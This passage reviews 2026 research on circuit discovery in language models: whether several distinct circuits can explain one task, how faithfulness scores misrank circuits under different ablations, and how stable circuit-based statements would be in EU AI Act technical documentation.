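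Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges that appeared in all five recovered 71% in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. The larger models seem to have more interchangeable routes, so fewer edges appear in all five conditions.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that edges specific to one band help the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they help their own. This result is probably weaker than it sounds. When they added these edges to the core common to all five conditions, the gain in every model equalled the whole difference in performance between the core and the full circuit. They therefore seem to have added all the circuit's remaining edges, including those shared by two, three or four conditions, which would be expected to help more than one band.

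A small advantage of two to three points on the circuit's own band remained. Resampling ablation is the suspected cause, because the advantage disappeared under zero ablation. But zero ablation damaged the three largest models so badly that there was almost no gain left to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was five to seven points, though it was not statistically significant. A slight specialisation by word frequency therefore remains possible.

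In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, the circuits again differed in structure, and their edges transferred at 94% to 99%.

### Keeping edges or keeping nodes

These results come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that the discovery method selected. Many studies use a looser test that keeps every outgoing edge of a selected node.

Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the core common to all five conditions. The core's accuracy was 22 percentage points higher under the looser test in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%. The looser test therefore made a set of edges that could barely do the task look almost complete. It also hides differences between circuits that use different edges from the same nodes, so it cannot show whether a particular choice of edges is right.

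### A control with two rules

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules to test whether the procedure could detect two mechanisms when they exist. If it could not, high transfer between bands would mean little. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating MLP blocks did the reverse.

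The procedure distinguished the rules in all six models. Circuits from repeated runs on the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and adding the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

This is good evidence that the procedure can detect a large difference. But the two rules depend on different types of component, which makes them unusually easy to separate, so the control does not show that the procedure would distinguish two similar mechanisms in a language model. Bayat Makou and colleagues also note that the control does not test whether ACDC recovers the right edges.

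### When variants of a task need different circuits

Changing the form of a task can matter more than changing the frequency of its words. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as one with three names instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants in three models. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Circuits for one task can differ in function as well as structure. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines the consequences of such ambiguity when someone files an explanation with a regulator.

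Rai and colleagues also ran circuit discovery on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, although the circuit found for each task alone scored 0.12 or less on the other task. Most of its edges came from the two separate circuits. A faithful circuit may therefore combine two mechanisms, and comparing it with a reference circuit for only one of them would count the other's edges as errors.

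### Groups of neurons

Researchers often support a claim about a mechanism by intervening on a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. For example, the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, which changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz did not have Goodfire's neurons, so he selected his own groups of 12 in four models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

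Yavuz's main experiment used questions with two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. He replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from the first step alone, which asks for the main character. In 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, the model then favoured the intermediate answer. Usually, between one and eight of the neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the right answer, but in 4 of 13 where the preference was larger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data. He also looked only for subsets of the 12 selected neurons, and there may be others outside that group.

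Another experiment shows why comparing a group of neurons with random neurons is not enough. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their activations on questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so the experiment provided no evidence that these neurons carried information about any particular city.

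### Consistent or specific

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used six tasks and five models to test whether the same parts recur across examples of a task and whether those parts are specific to it. For each example, they selected the top 10% of nodes by EAP-IG score, and they defined the task's circuit as the nodes selected in at least half of the examples. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating the circuits of other tasks.

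| Nodes | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly task-specific. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Zeroing whole MLP blocks could damage almost any task, but the main conclusions also held under mean ablation.

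Changing the method altered the circuits more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A benchmark that scored RelP against an EAP-IG circuit would mostly measure how similar the two methods are.

### Three ways to repair the answer key

One solution is to build models in which only one circuit can do the task. Compiled models come close, and the strictness loss in InterpBench encourages the same property in trained models. Chen and colleagues criticise both kinds of benchmark for assuming a single right answer, but in these models that is a design goal, and researchers can check how well a model meets it. The criticism applies much more to hand-found circuits, and less to MIB's faithfulness scores, which give equal credit to different circuits that reproduce the behaviour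 equally well. Models built to have one circuit are less realistic, because they lack the redundant routes that make circuits in language models hard to find.

Benchmarks could also accept several circuits, which would be fairer, but nobody can list all the valid circuits in a language model. Choosing the smallest circuit may not leave just one either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which either of two components can carry an input bit to the output. The two circuits that contain only one of these components are equally small, and both give the right output for every input. But if a researcher forces one component to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1, and the circuit that contains only the other component wrongly predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the result of every such intervention. If researchers have not run these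 interventions, the paper recommends reporting that either pathway is enough.

In a large model, the practical approach is to accept any circuit that passes a sufficiently strict set of interventions. Testing only accuracy would be too lenient, since the three-edge shortcut would score well.

Bayat Makou and colleagues favour running discovery at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This is easy and removes a lot of noise, but the result is a poor answer key by itself. If two routes are interchangeable, different runs may find different ones, and keeping only the majority edges could drop some that the model uses. Chen and colleagues found only 11 edges common to all 20 of their indirect-object circuits, although those 11 alone still chose the right name more than 90% of the time. Recurring parts may also be general-purpose, as Li and Subramani found. A deterministic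 method will also return the same edges every time unless the researcher varies something. When Chen and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer, only 174 of the 608 edges it found appeared in every run.

Models built to have one circuit are the best of these options for edge-by-edge scoring. In an ordinary language model, if a method returns a circuit that differs from the reference circuit, researchers should test the difference further before counting it as an error. They can apply the same edge-level interventions to both circuits, on the original inputs and on new ones. If the returned circuit does as well as the reference, it is a valid alternative, and its extra edges are errors only if it works equally well without them.

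## A 2026 test of whether faithfulness scores prefer the better circuit

Accepting any circuit that passes strict enough interventions works only if the score for those interventions ranks better circuits higher. For most models the true mechanism is unknown, so researchers rely mainly on faithfulness scores. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested how far these scores can be trusted. It compared circuits of equal size and checked whether the more faithful one also gave the model's answers more often on new prompts.

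### Faithfulness and answer agreement

Every circuit $S$ in the study has two scores. The first is its faithfulness on 100 validation prompts $V$,

$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in V}\big[D_{KL}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $p_M$ and $p_S$ are the output probabilities of the intact model and of the circuit with everything else ablated. A perfect circuit scores 0 and all others score below it. Geng and colleagues computed $F$ separately with resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation.

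The second score, $Q$, is the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, even when that answer is wrong. It always uses resampling, averaged over three donor prompts that supply the replacement activations, so a circuit's $Q$ stays the same when the ablation used for $F$ changes. On Greater-Than, $Q$ instead measures how often the circuit outputs a valid year, whether or not the model outputs the same one.

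Faithfulness misranks two circuits if the one with the lower $Q$ gets the higher $F$. Suppose the only possible answers are "Mary" and "John", and the model gives "Mary" a probability of 60% on every prompt. Circuit A gives "Mary" 90% and circuit B gives it 49%. Circuit A's top answer always matches the model's, so its $Q$ is 100%, while circuit B's is always "John", so its $Q$ is 0%. But B's probabilities are much closer to the model's. Its $F$ is −0.02 and A's is −0.31, so faithfulness ranks B higher.

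### Circuits edited by a known amount

The study covers ten of InterpBench's semi-synthetic models and four tasks with published circuits: the indirect-object task, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym, in which GPT-2 small completes a three-letter acronym. The reference circuits range from 24 edges for Docstring to 963 for the indirect-object task. The Acronym circuit instead consists of eight whole attention heads.

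Geng and colleagues first tested the score without using any discovery method. They made candidate circuits by replacing some components of a reference circuit with the same number from outside it. They replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the reference, with up to 30 random versions at each level. The indirect-object task had 180 candidates, which make 16,110 pairs.

With resampling, faithfulness scores misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of candidate pairs on the four published-circuit tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench models. Misranking rates were much higher with other ablations. Under zero ablation, the rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than chance, and on two InterpBench models it reached 70%.

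When selecting by faithfulness under zero ablation gave the wrong candidate on Greater-Than or Acronym, that circuit's $Q$ was on average more than 25 percentage points lower than the better candidate's. The largest average gap was 61 points, in comparisons between one InterpBench reference circuit and its edited versions.

Pooling the counts over all candidate pairs separates frequent misranking from costly misranking:

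| Models | Ablation used for $F$ | Pairs misranked | Pairs misranked with a loss of at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuits | Resampling | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| Published circuits | Mean | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| Published circuits | Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| InterpBench | Resampling | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| InterpBench | Mean | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| InterpBench | Zero | 33.2% | 23.2% |

Miller and colleagues had already shown that faithfulness scores change with the ablation used. In this test, changing the ablation also changed the ranking of the circuits often enough to matter.

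The overall rates make the task look easier than it usually is, because most pairs contain candidates with very different numbers of edits, and a circuit with one wrong edge is easy to tell from one with 722. On the indirect-object task with resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs from different edit levels but 15.2% of pairs from the same level.

### Circuits from four discovery methods

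Circuits from the same discovery method are harder to choose between because they are often similar in quality. Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge-level subnetwork probing 30 times on each task, with different prompts each time, and cut every result to the size of the reference circuit. They then compared circuits from the same method.

On the four published-circuit tasks with resampling, faithfulness misranked 13.2% of circuit pairs from subnetwork probing, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. On InterpBench, the rates ranged from 2.5% for EAP-IG to 16.2% for subnetwork probing. EAP-IG probably has the lowest rate there because most of its circuits agreed with the model on every test prompt. Such circuits tie on $Q$, and tied pairs cannot count as misranked.

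Most of these errors were small. On the published-circuit tasks, the median loss was 0.67 points, which is two answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt and three donors. With 100 test prompts, the circuits in many of those pairs might swap ranks on a fresh sample. The circuit with the better faithfulness score was at least five points worse in 36 of 5,316 pairs, or 0.7%.

The type of ablation again made a large difference. In 30 comparisons between the published indirect-object circuit and circuits from ACDC, faithfulness scores were higher for the better circuit every time with resampling and never with mean ablation.

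Changing the metric helped much less. Across all four methods, the misranking rate with resampling was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for the probability difference. Requiring all three metrics to agree would not prevent every misranking, because all three ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.5% of comparisons across the three ablations.

### Context distortion

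Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components still take input from components outside the circuit. When a researcher replaces those outside inputs, the circuit's components receive combinations of inputs that never occur in the intact model. One circuit may then score higher than another only because the replacements disrupt it less.

The idea resembles what Li and Janson call spoofing, and their results give it some independent support. They found that for whole circuits, optimal ablation does much less damage than counterfactual ablation, even though it removes at least as much information about the input. Some of the damage from counterfactual activations must therefore come from the replacement values, even when the two sentences are similar.

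Realistic values can combine into an unrealistic state. Suppose a model's natural activations in two dimensions all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin and include the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching coordinates eventually produces such states for almost any shape of the natural region. They also measured shifts away from natural activations under three common kinds of intervention.

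A shift of this kind is harmless if it does not affect later layers. But it can produce the answer the researcher hoped for through a pathway the model does not normally use, as seems to have happened with the carry variable in Llama-3.1. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody has ground truth for which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery outputs. The two circuits in each pair differed in $Q$ by at least half a point, and faithfulness had to prefer the wrong one on both the validation and the test prompts. The researchers then put some of the intact model's signals back into the ablated connections, without changing either circuit:

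1. They grouped the ablated connections by the component that receives them.
2. They restored a random 80% of the groups and checked whether faithfulness now preferred the circuit with the higher original $Q$. They tried ten such selections.
3. They repeated this with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, where possible choosing from a selection that had already worked.
4. They checked every successful selection on the test prompts.

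In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically the connections into a single component.

This is good evidence that the surrounding signals affect which circuit looks more faithful, but weaker evidence that intact signals correct the ranking, because the search had up to 50 attempts at each pair and needed only one success. The test prompts guard against a selection that works only on the validation prompts, but not against rankings that almost any change of context would reverse. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same search to 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. If it reversed most of those as well, the experiment would show that the rankings are easy to reverse, not that distortion had made them wrong.

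The restored signals may also contain information that the circuit could not compute alone. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and offer restoration as a diagnostic, not as a new way to score circuits.

### Which circuit is better?

Context distortion does not fully explain the results with resampling, where $F$ and $Q$ use the same kind of ablation and any distortion affects both. They differ in the prompts and in what they measure, and the example with circuits A and B shows that the difference in measurement alone can produce a misranking. It is also debatable whether A is the better circuit in that example, because it gives the right answer but is far more confident than the model.

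With zero ablation, $F$ and $Q$ use different replacements, and the high misranking rates show that the two ablations often favour different circuits. This is a failure of zero ablation only if resampling is the better standard. There are good reasons to think it is, but the study assumes it. If $Q$ had used zero ablation, faithfulness under resampling would probably have had the higher misranking rate.

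More fundamentally, the study compares two measures of behaviour and does not measure how many of the true edges a circuit contains. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. In their InterpBench results, one model's reference circuit has a $Q$ of 97.8%, while the circuits from the four discovery methods average from 98.5% to 100%. Ranking by $Q$ would therefore put the reference circuit last, even though the network was trained to use it.

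The low misranking rates under resampling partly support faithfulness. The study's closest approximation to a test against ground truth is its comparison of InterpBench reference circuits with their edited versions. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 50 of 1,769 such pairs, and none of the errors meant a loss of five points or more. With zero ablation, it misranked 539, and 364 of those errors meant a loss of at least five points. Faithfulness under resampling therefore seems good enough to reject a circuit that gets many answers wrong, but not to choose between two circuits that get nearly all of them right.

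### Checking the answer keys

$Q$ is more useful for checking the reference circuits themselves. The published Docstring circuit gives the model's answer on only 34% of test prompts. The Acronym circuit does so on 88%, the indirect-object circuit on 99%, and the ten InterpBench references on 97.3% to 100%. The published Greater-Than circuit names a valid year 99.7% of the time.

Part of the Docstring shortfall comes from resampling. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested an eight-head version of the same circuit on 10,000 prompts. Its overall agreement with the model works out to about 44% with resampling and 62% with mean ablation. The circuit is also too small. An ACDC circuit with 129 edges agreed with the model on about 66% of the prompts under resampling. When Geng and colleagues limited discovery methods to 24 edges, the same number as in the reference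 circuit, no method averaged more than 37%.

Docstring is therefore a poor answer key for counting false positives, but it could still show whether a method finds the few edges the original researchers identified.

GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of the indirect-object prompts wrong, so a circuit that always gave the right name would score about as well as the published circuit's 99%. Zhang and colleagues looked at the errors separately and found that, with mean ablation, the published circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but reproduced only 15% of its mistakes.

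They then searched for the missing parts. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit raised the share of reproduced mistakes from 14% to 75% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41%. Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given, which has no role in the published account. When the researchers replaced the information from a word such as "bone" with that from "snack", the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 mistakes it had newly reproduced.

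The published circuit is thus a reasonable key for how the model succeeds at the task and a poor one for how it fails.

InterpBench's references do far better on this check, as expected, since its models were trained to contain them. However, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, because the listed edges alone can omit part of what those components contribute. In one model, this turned 30 listed edges into 587. The high $Q$ is good evidence that the reference contains the right components, but little evidence about whether the shorter list of edges is right. Adding so many edges also meant that many of the edges in the edited circuits hardly mattered. Swapping one of the 587 lowered $Q$ by an average of 0.01 points.

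For ordinary language models, where the correct circuit is unknown, the results favour ablating with counterfactual activations, as MIB does, over using means or zeros. They do not give an error rate for MIB, which averages faithfulness over ten circuit sizes. MIB's faithfulness rankings already disagree with its ground-truth rankings. Researchers who have only faithfulness scores can at least check whether a ranking stays the same under a different ablation. *CircuitKIT* makes this easier by reporting results for several ablations separately.

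*Slaying the Hydra* adds a check called kill, which patches the circuit, lets the rest of the model recompute, and measures how much of the behaviour the model loses. If a circuit looks faithful only because the replacements don't disrupt it, patching it should have little effect. But a low kill score can also mean that other components have compensated, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

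The model's right and wrong answers can be separated on MIB's tasks too. For Gemma-2 on the ARC challenge questions, Zhang and colleagues found that a circuit with 1% of the edges preserved 80% of the model's correct choices and 54% of its errors. This gap may reflect confidence, because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, and any disturbance changes a narrow decision more easily. In Llama-3.1, a circuit with 2% of the edges preserved 80% of the correct choices on the same task and 55% of the errors, but only 47% of the correct choices that were as narrow as the errors.

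## A 2026 study of circuit evidence in EU technical documentation

A company that wants to explain its model to a regulator has no known mechanism to check its explanation against. It has to choose a discovery method, an ablation and a metric, and another analyst who chose differently could reach a different explanation of the same model. In August 2026, Mahale measured how often that would happen if the explanation were written as a statement for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires.

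### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Many of its rules concern high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review explains, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which puts a system on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Four provisions come closest to requiring an explanation of how a system works.

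Two of them are in the list of what a provider's technical documentation must contain, which the European Commission's *Annex IV* page reproduces. Point 2(b) covers design specifications, "namely the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", along with the main design choices, what the system is meant to optimise and the output it should produce. Point 2(e) requires the provider to assess which human oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its outputs.

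Under the third provision, Article 14(4)(c), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available", according to the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The fourth, Article 86(1), covers certain decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system. According to the Commission's *Article 86* page, people affected by such a decision have the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

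None of these provisions requires circuit-level evidence. The phrase "general logic" comes closest, but it appears in a point about design, and nobody designs the circuits that form during training. A provider can describe the general logic by explaining what information the system receives, what it was trained to predict and how its output leads to a decision. Point 2(e) and Article 14 are about interpreting outputs, and a circuit may be of little use for that. Article 86 is about a single decision, while a circuit usually describes average behaviour over many prompts. The explanation also has to come from the deployer, who may have no access to the model's weights.

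Mahale assumes that providers must document how a system reaches its decisions, and calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of such evidence. It is reasonable to guess that some providers will volunteer this evidence, but the law requires less than Mahale assumes.

The reliability of a circuit still matters if a provider files one, because Article 11(1) requires documentation to demonstrate compliance and give authorities the information they need to assess it. A statement that would change with the analyst's settings meets neither requirement.

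These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements for documentation and human oversight. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products under EU safety legislation. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

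Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has applied since August 2, 2026. Its practical effect before December 2027 is unclear, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk.

Outside assessors will also see only some of these filings, because the European Union's list for designating assessment bodies currently covers only biometric systems among the stand-alone uses. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, would assess its own documentation, and a national authority might read it later.

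### From a set of choices to a statement

Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and varied seven kinds of analytic choice, or axes, including the discovery method, ablation, evaluation metric, threshold, prompts and random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and combining them gave 15,840 specifications, each a complete set of choices. Psychologists developed this design, called a multiverse analysis, to check whether a finding depends on choices that researchers could reasonably have made differently.

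For each specification, Mahale ran the discovery method and passed the circuit to fixed code, which turned it into a structured statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV. The code classifies each circuit by a few properties, including the band of layers it occupies and its size class. Fixed code always gives the same statement for the same circuit, whereas two people, or a language model asked twice, might describe it in different words. Any difference between statements must therefore come from the circuits.

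The flip rate $F$ is the share of pairs of specifications that lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of $N$ specifications lead to statement $c$,

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}.$$

Suppose ten specifications produce "early layers" five times, "late layers" three times and "middle layers" twice. Of the 45 possible pairs, 10 agree on "early layers", 3 on "late layers" and 1 on "middle layers". The other 31 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%.

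Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding whether a statement is stable enough to file. Let $\pi^*$ be the share of specifications that lead to the most common statement, which is 50% in the example. The statement is filable at tolerance $\alpha$ if

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

At a tolerance of 5%, at least 95% of specifications have to produce the same statement. Two specifications picked at random could still disagree almost 10% of the time, because they are guaranteed to agree only if both are among that 95%.

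To use the rule, a provider lists the choices a competent analyst could defend, cites a source for each option, and publishes the code that writes the statement. It then reports $\pi^*$, the flip rate and how often each option failed to produce a statement, and breaks down any pooled figure by group. The rule appeals to regulators because nobody has to decide which settings are correct.

### The headline result and circuit size

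Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a statement. The flip rate among these was 73.2%, and the most common statement accounted for 41.1%. Filing that statement would require a regulator to accept a tolerance of 58.9%. One of the two most common statements placed the computation in early layers, and the other placed it in late layers.

Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced the flip rate to 59.4%, so no single convention would solve the problem. Mahale registered the grid and the analysis before the main run, which left little room to select settings that happened to disagree.

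However, much of the 73.2% is disagreement about size. A threshold rule, rather than one of the seven axes, set the circuit size for each specification, and sizes ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, or from 0.03% of GPT-2 small's graph to about 31%. Because the statement includes a size class, a very small circuit and a very large one get different statements even if the large one contains the small one. Mahale's published counts imply that about four-fifths of all pairs combined circuits of different sizes, and that these pairs produced about 92% of the disagreements.

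When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.1%, still above the threshold Mahale had set in advance. This is a much better estimate of how often two analysts would disagree about the mechanism itself.

The 27.1% is an average over very different results. The table shows the flip rate at each size for discovered and random circuits.

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
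|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The average counts every pair once, so the smallest and largest circuits, which are the most numerous, make up nearly 90% of it. Without the two largest sizes, the flip rate at equal size would be about 45%. The 27.1% average understates the flip rate for the small circuits that people could read and interpret.

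Discovered circuits were steadier than random ones overall. Applying the same weights to the random circuits gives a flip rate of about 42%. The discovered circuits are steadier at every size up to 200 edges, so the discovery methods do find something that persists when the settings change. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the discovered circuits disagree far more often than the random ones.

The reversal probably occurs because a large random sample of edges is spread over the layers in nearly the same proportions every time, so the code keeps returning the same statement. Discovered circuits of that size depart from these proportions in different directions under different settings. The middle of the table is therefore the study's best evidence that the choice of settings systematically changes the explanation, although it rests on only 928 specifications.

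The last two rows show a weakness in the filability rule. All the circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same statement, so a provider who considered only circuits of that size could pass at any tolerance. But random circuits of that size would pass too. Agreement between specifications is evidence that a discovery method has found something only if random circuits agree less, and the rule does not require that comparison.

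### Whether the circuits behave alike

Different statements would matter less if the circuits behind them performed the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues had argued for circuits that differ in structure. Mahale tested this by checking whether two circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but two circuits that are each right about half the time will agree on many prompts by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

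$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here chance alone would produce about 59.7%, which leaves a kappa of only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable and that the statements are not different descriptions of one mechanism.

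I don't think a single low kappa can support that much.

The circuits' average accuracy rose with size from 51% to 95%. The task is a choice between two names, so 51% is close to guessing, and two circuits whose answers are random guesses cannot agree beyond chance, whatever edges they contain. A third of the 7,561 specifications that produced a statement had circuits with ten edges, the smallest size in the study.

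The largest circuits have the opposite problem. When two circuits are right 95% of the time, kappa depends mostly on whether they fail on the same few prompts. They could use the same mechanism and still fail on different prompts, because ablation removed different edges from each. Zhang and colleagues found that the published indirect-object circuit reproduces few of GPT-2 small's mistakes, which shows that errors may reveal little about the main mechanism.

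Mahale also reports that the median overlap between two circuits was 4%, measured as the number of edges they share divided by the number in either. If that median covers all pairs, differences in circuit size again explain much of the low overlap. A ten-edge circuit that lies inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of 0.1%. By the published counts, nearly half of all pairs differ so much in size that their overlap could not exceed 4%, even if one circuit contained the other.

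Mahale also predicted that the statements would disagree more than the circuits' answers. In the pooled data they did, by 33 percentage points, which exceeded the 10-point threshold set in advance. Among circuits of the same size, the difference was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those six the answers disagreed more than the statements. Mahale reports both results and warns that the pooled one alone would be misleading.

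The statements may also contradict each other less than they appear to. The published indirect-object circuit runs through much of the network, and EAP gives its highest scores to edges near the end. An analyst using a method like EAP might therefore report late layers, while another whose method scores early edges higher might report early ones, and both would be describing part of the same mechanism. A regulator who read only one of the two statements would still have an incomplete description of it.

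### Whether published settings are equally good

Mahale counts a setting as defensible if it appears in a published implementation. This is a sensible way to keep the researcher's own preferences out of the grid, but published settings are not all equally good, and the flip rate gives them the same weight. For instance, researchers have published circuits found with zero ablation, which is probably a worse choice than resampling.

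The rate also depends on how many versions of each option the grid contains. If five specifications lead to "early layers" and five to "late layers", the most common statement has a share of 50%. Adding 40 minor variations of the first five that also lead to "early layers" raises that statement's share to 90% without any new evidence. Mahale's requirement to cite a source for every option would limit this padding but not prevent it, because the literature contains many near-duplicate options.

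For the same reason, the measured flip rate is not a lower bound, although Mahale calls it one. Mahale argues that the software lacked some defensible options, such as optimal ablation, so a complete grid would show at least as much disagreement. But if the missing options mostly led to the most common statement, including them would lower the flip rate.

Many real analysts keep their software's default settings, so two of them would probably agree more often than two random specifications would. That agreement would mean little if it came only from shared defaults.

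Another reason for caution is that 52.3% of specifications produced no statement. These failures were more common with some metrics than with others, so the remaining 7,561 specifications are not a balanced sample of the grid. Nobody knows whether a balanced sample would have a higher or lower flip rate. The most common statement accounts for only about 20% of all 15,840 specifications. One of the software's seven discovery objectives did not run on its own standard task, which weakens confidence in tools that might one day produce evidence for regulators.

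### Whether a benchmark could narrow the choice

A benchmark could remove some settings before anyone counts the disagreements, most easily by requiring a minimum level of faithfulness or accuracy. This would exclude circuits that do little better than guessing, which few people would defend as explanations of how GPT-2 small finds the right name.

A faithfulness threshold would not leave a single answer, because one task can have several faithful circuits, as Chen and colleagues found. A strict threshold would also favour large circuits, which in Mahale's study agree with each other about as well as random circuits do. The choice of faithfulness score is itself one of the disputed settings.

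Researchers could run the same grid of settings on the models in InterpBench, which were each trained to contain a known circuit. The circuit determines the correct statement, so researchers could count how often each setting leads to it, which would measure error instead of disagreement. If one ablation led to the wrong statement on most models, there would be a reason to drop it that didn't depend on anyone's preferences. The result might not carry over to a language model, but it would be better evidence for choosing a setting than its use in an earlier publication.

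A different approach is to use all the configurations and file only the edges they share. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) prunes one set of attribution scores under several configurations and gives each edge a stability score, the share of configurations that keep it. The edges kept by every configuration form the consensus circuit. According to *CIRCUS*, this circuit is 28 times smaller than the union of all the circuits and retains 86% of the full graph's causal influence.

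The reduction is impressive, but the configurations share a single attribution run, so they cannot show what would happen with another discovery method or metric. If they differ only in the cutoff applied to one ranked list of edges, the consensus is the circuit with the strictest cutoff. Requiring unanimity across Mahale's grid would be far more demanding. The grid produced 2,492 circuits with only ten edges each, so the consensus could have at most ten and might well have none.

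### One model and one task

Mahale names the use of only one model and one task as the limitation most likely to change the flip rate. A larger model has more layers and components, which gives the statements more ways to differ, but the flip rate could rise or fall. The narrow confidence interval around the headline figure, from 72.5% to 73.8%, applies only to the model tested.

Some evidence suggests that unstable circuits are a wider problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested EAP-IG by resampling its inputs, paraphrasing prompts, changing its settings and adding noise, and found that the circuits varied under nearly all of these changes. But they did not turn the circuits into regulatory statements, so their results cannot confirm a flip rate.

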